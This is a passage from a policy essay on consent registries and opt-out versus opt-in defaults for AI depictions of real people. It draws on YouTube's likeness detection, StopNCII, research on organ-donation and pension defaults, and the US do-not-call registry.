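The foundation also does not say how many people have registered, so it is unclear from the famous supporters alone whether the registry has attracted mainly performers or a broad public.

CAA's co-chairman, Kevin Huvane, praised the underlying standard for giving artists "clear, enforceable control". The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) points out that the registry cannot yet compel anyone to honour it, which is hard to reconcile with Huvane's claim. Blanchett was more cautious, saying at the launch that "A registry will not solve all the problems overnight", as quoted in Henning's *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament*. She suggested that it could later become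 part of the infrastructure for binding rules.

The law firm Venable takes a similar view in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026). It treats the registry mainly as a record of what someone wanted, which could support a claim under existing law but creates no right to sue. If Congress passed the NO FAKES Act, a company's failure to consult the registry might count as evidence that it knowingly disregarded someone's rights. Until then, Venable expects concern for reputation to drive adoption. That seems plausible for the large developers, but four months after the launch the foundation could not point to any that had adopted the registry.

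Venable also raises a problem that better software could not solve. A studio could make broad AI permission a condition of employment, so that "allowed with terms" became a standard contract concession. Streep could presumably refuse such a clause, but a background actor might have to accept it, and the registry would then record a permission the actor never wanted to give. Even if many lesser-known performers registered, that would not prove the registry protected them, because a count of registrations would not show which permissions were given unwillingly.

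People may also have to record the same refusal more than once. A month after the registry opened, Authentic Interactions (2026) launched the Digital Likeness Directive, another open standard that lets people control AI recreations of themselves. Venable lists several older systems for stating AI preferences, most of them designed for websites, like the robots.txt file that site owners use to ask crawlers to stay away. An agency can file with all of them for its clients, but the teacher would have to find each one herself.

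### YouTube's likeness detection

YouTube already checks videos for the faces of enrolled people, as a face-based opt-out would require, but only videos posted on its site. When its software finds a possible match in a new upload, the enrolled person can review the video and file a privacy complaint.

Even if few people opt out by face, the software has to detect every face in a video, including children's, to find theirs. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on faces that do not match and cannot identify people who have not signed up. For those who have, it stores the template, their legal name and the video of their face for up to three years after they last signed in.

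False matches do less harm here than they would in an image generator, because the software does not remove anything. The enrolled person looks at the video and can dismiss it, though this leaves the work of checking to the person who needs protection. YouTube warns that the results may include real footage, such as clips of a creator's own videos on other channels, which its privacy rules do not allow people to remove.

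A correct match does not guarantee removal either. YouTube considers whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether the person is uniquely identifiable, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. It also makes exceptions for parody and satire. YouTube specifies in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* that these exceptions apply even to critiques of world leaders. A senator may therefore have more trouble than the teacher in getting a fake removed, one of the few cases where prominence is a disadvantage.

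The order in which YouTube offered the tool fits the claim that opt-outs favour the powerful. CAA's clients and top creators got it first, followed by members of the Partner Program, who earn money from their videos. In March 2026 YouTube added a pilot for government officials, political candidates and journalists. It would not tell Axios who had access, even when asked about President Trump (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). Entertainers followed, with support from CAA, United Talent Agency, WME and Untitled Management. YouTube opened the tool to all creators aged 18 or over only after that. Until then, people with small channels had no tool on the platform for finding fakes of themselves, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*.

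The last step in that sequence is evidence for the other side. The teacher can now enrol for free, on nearly the same terms as MrBeast, if she opens a channel and lives in a country where the tool is available. Entertainers, however, do not need a channel of their own, according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities*. YouTube also builds its templates partly from a creator's own videos, so someone who has never posted one presumably gets a template based on the verification video alone.

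Timing is a bigger problem for the teacher. YouTube describes a one-time search of each new upload, which suggests that the tool would not find a fake posted before she enrolled. An actor whose agency enrols all its clients as a precaution is in the system before the first fake appears. The teacher has no reason to think about enrolling until she hears of a fake, and she would have to report that one herself. The tool also covers only faces, although YouTube planned to extend it to voices during 2026.

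Usage appears to be low. The Partner Program had 4 million eligible creators, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18*, but not all of them necessarily enrolled. YouTube has called the number of removal requests "very small", as TechYes' *Youtube likeness detection ai deepfake expansion all adults* reports. That could mean that few people enrolled, the software found few fakes, or creators did not mind the ones it found. Determining who benefits would require enrolment figures for large and small channels.

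### StopNCII and its list of hashes

StopNCII is a free service, run by the British charity SWGfL, for people who fear that someone will share intimate pictures of them without consent. (NCII stands for non-consensual intimate images.) A user selects the picture on their own phone or computer, which computes the hash, and only the hash leaves the device. StopNCII passes the hash to participating platforms, which compare it with the pictures people post and remove a match if it breaks their rules.

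The person in the picture must be at least 18, have been an adult when it was taken, and have the file. Faked pictures qualify as well as real ones. Because the service only needs to recognise a file, users do not have to prove their identity with a passport or a face scan. It works equally well for the actor and the teacher, and of the three systems it gives the least advantage to people with agents or public profiles.

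People have used StopNCII.org to protect 2 million images, according to UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online*. One person can submit many images, so the figure is not a count of people, nor does it show how many of them were famous. It does suggest that an opt-out can reach a substantial scale without a celebrity campaign, at least when the harm is severe and the form requires little information. StopNCII.org is the only one of the three systems with a published usage figure of any size.

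Requiring the file limits what the service can do about AI fakes. If a pupil makes a nude fake of the teacher, the teacher needs a copy to submit a hash, but she may only have heard about it from a colleague. Any new fake the pupil makes will have a different hash. The service also depends on which platforms take part. The UK Safer Internet Centre wants more of them to join in 2026, and wants hashes to reach its partners automatically.

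### Paying someone to search

Some companies sell the search itself. The New York Times reported in 2022 that PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, charged $29.99 a month for searches and up to $299.99 a month for plans that included help removing pictures. That is about $360 a year for searches alone and about $3,600 for the most expensive plan. Many teachers could afford the basic plan for a month or two, but few could keep paying for the most expensive one. Other firms, such as Loti and Vermillio, have worked with talent agencies, so an actor with an agent may get monitoring without shopping for it.

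These services can find only what is on the open web. They would have been little use to a teacher whose pupils shared fakes in a group chat, whereas an actor's fakes tend to appear publicly. A stranger with a photograph of the teacher can also use a public face search engine to find out who she is.

### Which person, or any person

Most of these difficulties arise because an opt-out system must work out which person a picture shows. For uploads, an opt-in system can start by checking only whether the picture shows a real person, which is easier. If it does, the generator refuses until someone supplies verified permission. ByteDance's block on reference pictures of real people worked this way in February 2026. It didn't rely on a list of people who had objected, so the teacher did not need to have heard of Seedance to be protected.

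When a user of an opt-in system claims to have someone's permission, the software compares the face with only that person's template. At an error rate of one in a million per comparison, the chance of a false match is one in a million, compared with 63 per cent for the list of a million people. An opt-out system that works by face also needs biometric data from people who don't want to be depicted, while an opt-in system needs it only from those who do.

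Recognition errors harm different people under the two defaults. If an opt-out system fails to recognise a teacher who has opted out, a pupil can make a fake image of that teacher. Under opt-in, a woman editing her own photograph may be refused a picture she was entitled to make because the system fails to recognise her. An opt-in rule would also hinder many harmless requests, such as brightening a holiday snapshot with strangers in the background, which gives a company that makes billions of images a week a reason to dislike it.

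The advantage of opt-in is smaller when the request contains only text. Almost any plausible name belongs to somebody, so a generator can't block them all. It would need a list of the names that lead the model to produce a recognisable face. The advantage nearly disappears with finished images. A photorealistic face that the model has invented looks just as real as Bryan Cranston's, so the software needs data on Cranston's appearance to tell the two apart. This may partly explain why Sora could depict him under a rule that supposedly required his consent.

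An opt-in system therefore still needs a list of well-known faces to protect the actor, but the list is short, and a developer could compile it without waiting for anyone to enrol. The system does not need to know who the teacher is to protect her from fakes that start with an uploaded photograph.

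## Why most people stay with the default

A registry can protect only the people who join it, and most people stay with the default when changing it requires them to act. Psychologists and economists measure this default effect by comparing the share of people who end up with an option when they get it unless they refuse with the share who end up with it when they have to ask for it. Their evidence, mostly from organ donation, pensions and shopping, gives good reason to expect that few teachers would sign up to refuse depiction, although some of the psychological explanations cannot apply to a teacher who has never heard that she has a choice.

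### Effort, advice and the starting point

Staying with a default takes no effort, but leaving it may mean filling in a form, making a phone call or, for organ donation, facing the discomfort of thinking about one's own death. Governments can make leaving easier or harder. Chile once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity cards, but later required a notarised statement, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019). Using a depiction registry that requires proof of identity is closer in effort to getting a notarised statement than to ticking a box.

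People also treat a default as advice. They assume whoever set it thought it suited most people, so they are more likely to keep a default set by someone they trust. A teacher who distrusts AI companies would probably give little weight to an opt-out rule written by one.

People also measure gains and losses from the default, and losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size. Two employees may earn the same and be offered the same pension plan, yet each prefers to keep their current arrangement, because the one who already pays in sees leaving as losing a pension, while the one who doesn't sees joining as losing take-home pay.

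### Organ donation

The best-known evidence is a 2003 paper by the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein. In an online experiment, they asked 161 people to imagine they had just moved to a new state. One group learned that residents were organ donors unless they objected, and another that residents were donors only if they agreed. A third group had no default and had to choose. People could change their status with a single mouse click. The share who ended up as donors was 82 per cent under the opt-out rule, 42 per cent under the opt-in rule and 79 per cent with no default.

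Clicking takes hardly any effort, so effort cannot explain much of that 40-point gap. The group without a default gives some idea of what people want when they have to choose. By that measure, about 37 in every 100 people ended up with an outcome they didn't want under the opt-in rule, compared with about 3 under the opt-out rule. A survey that asked people about depiction without a default would help show which rule matches more people's wishes. The answer might well differ between a cartoon and a realistic video.

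The choices in the experiment were imaginary, but Johnson and Goldstein also collected real consent rates from 11 European countries. The table converts their figures into the share of people who switched from their country's default.

| Country | Rule for people who did nothing | Share who left the default |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Not a donor | 27.5% |
| United Kingdom | Not a donor | 17.2% |
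| Germany | Not a donor | 12% |
| Denmark | Not a donor | 4.3% |
| Sweden | Donor | 14.1% |
| Belgium | Donor | 2% |
| Poland | Donor | 0.5% |
| Portugal | Donor | 0.4% |
| France | Donor | 0.09% |
| Hungary | Donor | 0.03% |
| Austria | Donor | 0.02% |

The countries in the lower seven rows are the closer parallel to an opt-out list for depiction, because people there had to register a refusal. In five of them, fewer than one person in a hundred had done so, although about one in five people in the experiment declined when they had to choose. The comparison is rough, because the Europeans faced a real choice and may be more willing to donate than the people in the experiment. Still, Austria's figure does not prove that 99.98 per cent of Austrians had agreed to donate. Sweden's figure shows that refusals do not always stay close to zero.

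Publicity may not raise enrolment much. When the Netherlands created a national organ donor register in 1998, it ran an education campaign and sent more than 12 million letters to a population of 15.8 million, but the consent rate did not change. If the Human Consent Foundation wrote to every teacher in Europe, most of them might not respond.

The default had a much smaller effect on actual donations than on recorded consent. Johnson and Goldstein compared donation rates from 1991 to 2001, adjusting for transplant infrastructure, education and religion. They estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out rules and 14.1 under opt-in rules, an increase of 16 per cent. Another team estimated an increase of 56 per cent, using data only from 1999 and including more of Eastern Europe. Families sometimes object to a relative's donation, and doctors may hesitate to treat silence as consent.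 *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of the field, treats presumed consent as one factor among many and urges investment in the health services that recover and transplant organs. A depiction registry can likewise fail to protect people after they have enrolled.

### Pensions

Pensions allow a cleaner comparison, because an employer can change the default and leave the rest of the plan alone. In a 2001 paper, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a large American company that had begun to enrol new employees in its retirement plan unless they declined. Participation among new employees rose from 37 to 86 per cent. It rose most in the groups that had been least likely to sign up, from 13 to 80 per cent among people earning less than $20,000 and from 19 to 75 per cent among Hispanic employees. It also rose more than average among Black and younger employees.

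Many of the new savers also kept the plan's preset contribution rate and fund, although few employees had picked that combination when they had to choose for themselves. In *For Better or for Worse*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2001) found that automatic enrolment brought more people into pension plans but kept many of them at a low savings rate in a cautious fund. On average, the two effects on savings roughly cancelled out, though people who would otherwise have saved the least accumulated more.

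The settings of a protective default for depiction would matter for the same reason. If a generator blocked only sexual images by default, most people would have only that protection, including those who would have preferred a block on every realistic fake.

### How far the evidence holds up

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons of opt-out and opt-in rules, with 73,675 participants in all. The average effect was d = 0.68, where d is the gap between two groups measured in standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, researchers can calculate d from the two shares, p₁ and p₂, with the formula

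d = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

which gives about 0.86 for the 82 and 42 per cent in the organ donation experiment. Across the yes-or-no studies, the opt-out rule raised the share of people with the preset option by 27 percentage points on average.

That average is a poor guide to any particular case. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a clear positive effect, 10 found no clear effect, and 2 found that the default backfired. Real differences between the studies, rather than chance, accounted for 98 per cent of the variation. Defaults worked better for consumer purchases and less well for environmental choices. Whether the choice benefited the chooser or someone else made no detectable difference. This removes one reason to doubt that findings about organ donors apply to people protecting themselves.

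Jachimowicz and colleagues also had two raters judge how strongly each study's design triggered the three causes. Defaults had larger effects when they looked like advice or the status quo. Ease made no detectable difference, but the studies seldom varied it as Chile did, so this is weak evidence about a registry that asks for a passport. Time also seems to matter. White and colleagues (2021) found in *The Limits of Defaults* that defaults had a marked advantage when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial one or none when they had longer.

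A more serious doubt concerns publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than failures. Defaults are one kind of nudge, a change in how a choice is presented that leaves every option open. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results from nudge research and reported an average effect size of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with models that estimate how many results are missing, and the average fell to 0.04.

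Maier and colleagues found evidence against any average effect for nudges that supply information or reminders. They called the evidence undecided for nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults. Their corrected average effect for these nudges was 0.12, or 0.23 when they kept only the most precise result from each study, and the plausible range ran from zero to an upper limit between 0.4 and 0.5. The dispute continues. In May 2026, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues reported a similar null result for attempts to change behaviour that affects the climate, in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

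Critics of the correction think the average was never worth calculating. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, point out that the pooled data include text messages telling teenagers to go to bed and a cafeteria that served larger portions of pasta. They name defaults as a nudge with a large and well-known effect, and suggest that researchers may even have stopped testing them because the result is too obvious. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects on more technical grounds. The models behind the near-zero average assume that true effects spread evenly on both sides of it, which would mean that many nudges backfire, but 91 per cent of the published estimates are positive. Either researchers have hidden many backfiring nudges, or most nudges do a little good and some do a lot, and it is impossible to tell which from the data alone.

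Maier and colleagues accept that some nudges might work, and defaults are the strongest candidates. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested the studies they had collected for publication bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing, though they warn that such tests are unreliable when results vary this much. Pension records are more persuasive because they show what whole workforces did. *When Nudges Fail*, by the legal scholar Lauren Willis (2013), cites figures from the investment company Vanguard in which automatic enrolment nearly doubled participation among new employees, to over 85 per cent. The complete trial records of two large American "nudge units" avoid selective publication, but only one of their trials changed a default. It is therefore reasonable to expect that a default can have a large effect on who is protected from depiction, but 27 percentage points is not a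 reliable forecast of its size.

### Who stays

An opt-out rule may not leave teachers and actors equally exposed, because some people are more likely than others to stay with a default. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?*, Mrkva, Posner and colleagues (2021) found that defaults and other nudges had more effect on people with lower socioeconomic status, less knowledge of the subject and less skill with numbers. Their six studies included choices between credit cards and between retail products, health decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the real decisions of employees whose companies had enrolled them in a pension.

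Mrkva and colleagues found that a good default narrowed the gap between richer and poorer participants, while a bad one did the most harm to the poorest and least knowledgeable. These participants seem to have relied more on the preselected option partly because they felt more uncertain and anxious about the decision.

The pattern held in two later studies in the series that used incentives. Mrkva and colleagues also preregistered every study except the one on pensions, which used existing data, and reported every study they ran, so they are less likely to have selected favourable results. Earlier work had reached different conclusions. In 2002 Johnson and two other colleagues found that education and experience made no difference to default effects. Roberts argued in 2018 that poor people would respond less to nudges because their circumstances leave them less freedom to change what they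 do. The pension results by income and ethnicity fit Mrkva's account better than Roberts's.

An opt-out rule is a bad default for people who would rather not be depicted, so these findings predict that it would widen the gap between those who know about AI and those who do not. Knowledge of this particular subject may matter more than general education. A teacher may be better educated than many actors and still not know that a registry exists. The same findings predict that an opt-in rule would most help the people who know least, as long as nobody persuades them to opt in.

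### When companies want people to leave

Willis's article is about defaults that companies do talk people out of, which she calls "slippery", in contrast to the "sticky" defaults in pensions. Her main example is the overdraft on an American bank account. Banks had been charging fees when customers spent more than they had. Regulators responded with a protective default, modelled on automatic pension enrolment, that barred banks from charging the fees unless the customer had agreed to overdraft coverage.

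The overdraft default had only a limited effect. Banks earned money from customers who agreed to overdraft coverage, were in regular contact with them, and had considerable control over how to present the choice. In a 2013 post on the blog Credit Slips, Willis explained that banks had made staying with the default more of a burden than leaving it, even though staying is supposed to be easy. Banks also had a reason to concentrate on customers who overdrew often, because they brought in the most fees. The default would probably have helped these customers most.

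Nobody has much reason to oppose a default that enrolls people in a pension, because the employer, the plan's provider and most employees all gain from higher participation. Willis expects a protective default to fail when four conditions hold: a company has a strong reason to oppose it, the company can reach the people the default protects, those people find the decision confusing, and they are unsure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty also make people stay with a default when no company objects, so the same confused customer may stay or leave depending on whether a company that opposes the default reaches her.

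Regulators could restrict how people leave a default and how companies describe it. Willis doubts that this would be enough, partly because the US constitution protects commercial speech. Restrictions strict enough to work would also remove much of the free choice that made defaults attractive. She concludes that such defaults need substantive rules on what companies may do. She expected internet privacy to be the next test, and a review in the legal journal Jotwell recommended her article as a work of privacy law.

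If this argument holds for depiction, companies will push people toward being depicted whichever default a legislature picks. Under an opt-out rule, a company that profits from depictions has a reason to keep the form obscure and the procedure slow, as talent agents complained when Sora 2 appeared. Under an opt-in rule, it has a reason to collect consent in bulk, for instance through a clause in its terms of service that few people read. In both cases, more people would be open to depiction than would choose it if asked plainly.

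How well bulk consent works would depend on how easily the organization seeking it can reach people. A social network with its own image generator can ask all its users, and keep asking until they give in. A company that makes only a generator would find it harder to get a signature from a teacher who has never used its product, because it has no dealings with her. Her school could get one easily by adding a line to the form that covers staff photographs.

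Willis did not have to consider one person changing another's default, because banks needed an answer from the customer. If a generator accepts a ticked box as proof of permission, a pupil can tick it for a teacher, who then loses the default protection without knowing she had it.

### From pensions to depiction

Anyone using pension enrollment to predict what people will do about AI depiction has to allow for several differences. An employee who joins a company with a pension plan usually gets a form, or at least sees a deduction on her payslip. The money is hers, and she can change her mind next month.

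| | Workplace pension | Organ donation | AI depiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts on the default | The employer | Doctors, often after asking the family | Anyone with an image generator |
| How the person learns of the choice | A form or a payslip | A form, a letter or a campaign | Often by finding a fake |
| Who gains when people do nothing | Mostly the employee, under automatic enrolment | Patients who need organs, under an opt-out rule | Users and AI companies, under an opt-out rule |
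| When the person can put a mistake right | At any time | Only before death | Before the first fake, or too late to prevent it |

Two of the three causes of default effects depend on knowing what the default is. A teacher who has never heard of an opt-out list cannot take the default as advice or feel that signing up would mean giving up something she already has. She stays with the default because nobody has asked her to choose. In most of the experiments, researchers asked every participant, and some still kept the preset answer. These experiments help show what share of eligible people enrol once they know of a scheme, but they leave out everyone who never hears of it, so they probably understate how many people an opt-out rule would leave exposed.

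Johnson and Goldstein expected defaults to have little or no effect on people with firm preferences. A teacher who has just seen a nude fake of herself has a very firm preference and will fill in any form that might help, but she was unprotected by default when the fake was made. An actor, who runs a greater risk of being faked, is likely to form a firm view earlier.

Defaults for workplace savings and defaults for AI depiction differ most in what happens once they apply. An employer that enrols its staff in a savings plan also deducts the contributions from their pay, so the default is carried out automatically. An opt-in rule that exists only in a company's terms of use does not stop a pupil from generating a picture of someone who hasn't opted in. If the software refuses to make the picture, that is a prohibition, and the debate over whether nudges work is irrelevant to whether it stops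 him.

Telephone marketing resembles AI depiction more closely than pensions do, because in both cases a stranger acts first and the person affected has to object. However, people who receive a marketing call know there is something to object to, while people depicted by AI may not.

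## The do-not-call registry: who joined and who obeyed

In June 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened a national list for people who did not want sales calls. Companies may still call anyone who has not listed their number, so the default is opt-out. Within three years most adults said they had joined, which makes the list an important exception to people's tendency to keep a default that takes effort to change.

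### How the list works

*Implementation of the National Do-Not-Call Registry* (2005) describes how people signed up. It is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Registration was free, and people could register up to three numbers on a website by giving an email address and answering a confirmation message within 72 hours. They could also call a toll-free line from the phone they wanted to list, and the call confirmed the number. Neither route required proof of identity.

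Telemarketers must remove listed numbers from their calling lists at least every 31 days, according to the FTC's current guidance. The registry gives them only the telephone numbers, and they must certify that they will use the numbers solely to avoid calling people. The first five area codes are free, and sellers who need more pay a fee. That fee rose slightly in October 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Announces Increased Telemarketer Fees to Access the National Do Not Call* (2026). The maximum fine for calling a listed number is now $53,088, up from $11,000 in the early years.

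Charities, political campaigns and pollsters may still call listed numbers. A company may also call a customer for 18 months after their last purchase, or for three months after an enquiry, unless the customer tells it to stop.

Before 2003, people had to ask each company separately to stop calling, much as a public figure now has to opt out of each image generator separately. The FTC concluded that this was ineffective and too much work for consumers. Many states had also created do-not-call lists, and 17 of them had merged theirs into the national list by December 2004. Transfers from states supplied 17 per cent of the roughly 62 million numbers listed by August 2004. These transfers opted residents out in bulk, as the talent agency WME tried to do for its actors with a single notice to OpenAI, although the residents had first had to join their state's list.

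### Intentions, polls and counts

WirthlinWorldwide, an opinion research firm, asked 1,000 adults between 27 and 30 June 2003, just as registration opened, whether they planned to join the do-not-call registry. In households with incomes above $60,000, 63 per cent said they would definitely sign up and another 20 per cent that they might, according to MediaPost's *Don't Call the Elderly, the Wealthy, or the Married*. About half of all consumers said they would sign up, according to Chief Marketer's *Older and Wealthier Consumers Most Likely to Sign Up for DNC List*. People aged 18 to 24 were the least likely to plan to join.

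The polling company Harris Interactive later asked adults whether they had registered. In August 2003, 32 per cent said they had, according to MrWeb's *‘Do Not Call’ Registry Popular But Misunderstood* (2003). BetaNews' *3 out of 4 Registered for Do-Not-Call* reported 57 per cent in January 2004 and 76 per cent in December 2005. A further Harris poll, reported in PLANSPONSOR's *Most Americans Online Now*, found 72 per cent, so registration seems to have levelled off at around three-quarters of adults.

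The FTC counts telephone numbers, which is different again, because one person can list several and one landline can serve a whole family.

| Date | Adults who said they had registered | Numbers on the list |
|---|---|---|
| August to September 2003 | 32% | about 42 million |
| January 2004 | 57% | about 60 million |
| August to December 2005 | 76% | more than 100 million |
| September 2007 | – | more than 145 million |
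| September 2025 | – | 258.5 million |

The polls may overstate how many people joined the registry. Farbman (2005), in *Has the Do Not Call Registry Turned Out To Be a Survey*, estimated that about 45 per cent of landline numbers were on it in July 2005. Part of the gap between that figure and 76 per cent of adults arises because one counts lines and the other counts people, and because the estimates are five months apart. But Harris drew its January 2004 sample from an online panel, whose members may have been more willing to register on a website than other people. Some respondents may also have said they had registered when they had only meant to.

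Even with a generous allowance for error, this is far more than the share of people who left the default in most of the organ donation systems described earlier. One reason is that most people knew about the list. In the January 2004 poll, 91 per cent of adults had heard of it and 57 per cent had joined, so about 63 per cent of those who knew of it had signed up. Nearly everyone with a telephone had also received unwanted calls, often several times a week, and could expect some relief within months, whereas a teacher who has never seen a fake of herself has no such reminder.

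### Who signed up first

The most direct evidence on who joined comes from the registry's own records. *Who Signed Up for the Do-Not-Call List?* (Varian, Wallenberg and Woroch, 2004) used the listed numbers from the FTC, with some digits removed for privacy. It matched the numbers to places using the remaining digits, then compared each county's sign-up rate with its residents' characteristics. Rates were higher in counties with higher incomes and more education, and lower in counties with more Latino residents and more households in which people spoke little English. Internet access seemed to make no difference, perhaps because people could also register by phone.

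*The Economics of Privacy* (Hui and Png, 2006) summarises the same research, reporting that households with incomes above $100,000 or a college education were significantly more likely to register. Households with teenagers were less likely to, which Hui and Png could not explain.

The finding on education is less secure than the one on income. The 2004 abstract reports that registration rose with education, but *Social Interaction, Observational Learning, and Privacy* (Goh, Hui and Png, 2008) says the 2005 version of the research, *The demographics of the do-not-call list*, found that it fell. Goh, Hui and Png's own analysis covered 381 counties in the first nine weeks, excluding mobile phones and every state that had its own list. Income and household size were the only household traits they tested that had a detectable effect, with richer and smaller households registering more.

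Both teams used county averages, so many registrations in a rich county did not necessarily come from its richer residents. The Wirthlin survey asked individuals and suggests the same relationship with income, but it measured only what they planned to do.

Some of the gap may reflect need, because telemarketers have more reason to call people with money to spend. Knowledge of the trade may matter too. Chief Marketer's *Don't Call DMers Either* reports that almost 60 per cent of the direct marketers who answered a survey by the trade magazine Direct had put themselves on a do-not-call list, when fewer than half of US households had.

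### What the sign-up record implies for the claim about power

Richer counties registered more in the first weeks, which gives some support to the argument that opt-outs favour the well-off, but the difference was modest. In the Wirthlin survey, people in better-off households were about 1.3 times as likely as the average consumer to say they would sign up.

High enrolment also limits how large the gap can be. If 76 per cent of adults had registered, including everyone in the richest fifth, the other four-fifths would still have averaged 70 per cent, so the richest would have been only 1.4 times as likely to be on the list. A small group within the four-fifths, such as people who spoke little English, could have been much further behind without changing that average.

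In more recent figures, registration has no simple link with wealth. According to the FTC's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), Kentucky and Alabama, two of the poorer states, have more registered numbers per person than California or Washington. Mississippi, which is poorer still, is near the bottom. State averages are crude, and these include mobile phones and some disconnected lines, but they suggest that people who aren't rich use the registry too.

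However, people who did not join may have ended up worse off. Goh and colleagues found signs that telemarketers redirected calls from listed households to unlisted ones, which led more unlisted households to register. This seemed to drive later registrations more than people copying their neighbours did. *Privacy and Marketing Externalities* reports that a 1 per cent increase in the first wave of registrations was associated with a 3.1 per cent increase in later ones. If richer people joined first, poorer people probably received some of the calls that richer people avoided.

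A depiction registry could have the same effect on commercial fakes, because an advertiser who wanted a familiar face for a bogus endorsement could switch from an actor who had opted out to one who had not. But a pupil who wanted to humiliate a particular teacher would not switch to another target.

News coverage helped people find the registry, but each extra report had little effect. According to *Newspaper Reports and Consumer Choice*, a 1 per cent increase in news reports raised registrations by 0.018 per cent. The effect was larger when reports gave the registry's telephone number and web address.

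### Early compliance

In the January 2004 Harris poll, 92 per cent of people who had joined the registry reported fewer sales calls, and 25 per cent reported none since signing up. By December 2005, the share reporting none had fallen to 18 per cent, while another 61 per cent said they got far fewer.

The FTC had hoped to cut calls to registrants by 80 per cent, but nobody had measured how many calls people received before the list opened. In a 2004 survey by the Customer Care Alliance, a group of consulting firms, the average fell from about 30 calls a month to 6, which appeared to meet the target. The GAO doubted this result. Most registrants had to remember how many calls they had received more than three months earlier, only 20 per cent of the people approached had responded, and those with low incomes were greatly underrepresented. The interviewers had also wrongly listed charity calls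 among the banned ones.

According to the FTC, the same survey found that people not on the list received 22 calls a month, 16 more than registrants. Comparing the two groups avoids relying on old memories. But if telemarketers diverted calls to numbers not on the list, the 16-call gap exaggerates how much the list reduced calling overall.

A year later, the Customer Care Alliance found that 51 per cent of registrants still got calls they thought the list should block (*Phone Survey Reveals Disappointment with Do Not Call Registry*, 2005). Many of these calls may have been legal. In the January 2004 poll, 68 per cent of registrants did not know whether pollsters were allowed to call them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the list alongside the FTC, had by then opened 99 investigations and closed 54 because the calls broke no rule it could act on. Some people had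 forgotten they were the caller's customers.

Early complaints named just over 55,000 companies, but fewer than 45 had more than 100 complaints each, according to the FTC. That looks more like scattered mistakes and small offenders than open defiance by large firms. By December 2004 people had filed 675,337 complaints, equal to about 1 per cent of listed numbers. The FTC took the low rate as a sign of success, though the GAO pointed out that people might not have bothered to complain.

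Neither the FTC nor the FCC pursued every complaint. By the end of 2004 the government had filed ten lawsuits, four of them against firms accused of selling or promising bogus do-not-call protection. A face registry would probably attract the same fraud, and a bogus one could collect people's faces and passports as well as their money. The FCC also reached a $490,000 settlement with AT&T over alleged do-not-call violations, even though another part of the company ran the registry for the FTC. By the end of fiscal year 2006 the FTC had brought 28 cases and obtained $7.6 million in penalties, including $5.3 million that the satellite broadcaster DirecTV had agreed to pay, according to the Sun Journal.

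### Robocalls and callers out of reach

In the first six years after the list opened, the FTC collected 7.3 million do-not-call complaints (FTC 2010). It received 5 million in the 2021 fiscal year alone. Complaints then fell for three years before rising by a quarter, to 2.6 million, in the year to September 2025. The FTC announced that unwanted calls were still about 48 per cent lower than in 2021, but that figure is based on complaints, and people may stop complaining when they no longer expect a result.

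The 2025 total included 1.6 million complaints about robocalls, which play a recorded message, and about 800,000 about live callers. Sales robocalls are illegal without the recipient's written permission, whether or not the number is listed, so complaints about them mostly reflect the failure of that broader ban. Complaints about live callers are a better measure of whether callers obey the list, and there were about three for every thousand listed numbers. In the 2006 fiscal year, when the list was roughly half as long, people made about 1.15 million complaints of all kinds. Lawful telemarketers therefore seem to obey the list reasonably well.

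Technology also changed who was calling. A telemarketing firm in 2003 typically needed a call centre, staff and telephone lines, so regulators could find it and it had something to lose. Internet calling lets one person with a computer place huge numbers of automated calls cheaply, even from another country, and display a false number. A fine of $53,088 does not deter someone American agencies cannot identify or bring to court. Calls from impostors are among those people report most often, and impostors are already breaking more serious laws than the do-not-call rules. The FTC's complaint figures do not include callers' locations, so they cannot be used to measure how much of the problem comes from abroad.

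Suppose lawful firms obey the do-not-call list 99% of the time and illegal callers never do. If each group would otherwise make half of a person's unwanted calls, joining the list blocks about half of them. If illegal callers would make 90% of the calls, joining blocks only about 10%, even though lawful firms comply at the same rate. The same arithmetic applies to depiction registries when users can move from a commercial image generator to a model they run themselves.

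The FTC has responded by pursuing illegal callers directly. In 2023 it announced Operation Stop Scam Calls, which it called its largest crackdown on illegal telemarketing, and in 2024 it issued a rule against impersonating businesses or government. Complaints fell between 2021 and 2024, which is consistent with some success, but the decline began before either step.

Hui and Png warn that illegal spammers, who sent most spam, might use a proposed do-not-spam list of email addresses as a list of targets. A depiction registry that let anyone download its entries would carry a similar risk, since harassers could use it to find the people who most feared being faked.

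### What a face registry can copy

The easiest feature of the do-not-call registry to copy is its single list, which spared people from writing to every telemarketer. Lawmakers or the large AI companies could likewise agree on one registry for depictions, instead of the several that exist now.

A short sign-up form is harder to offer for faces than for phone numbers, because someone who calls from a phone shows that they control its number without giving a name. The closest equivalent for a face is a brief live video, which could show that an applicant has the face she is registering. A registry that recorded only refusals might not need her passport as well, since a false refusal usually does less harm than a false permission. But it would have to detect applicants who used a deepfake of someone else.

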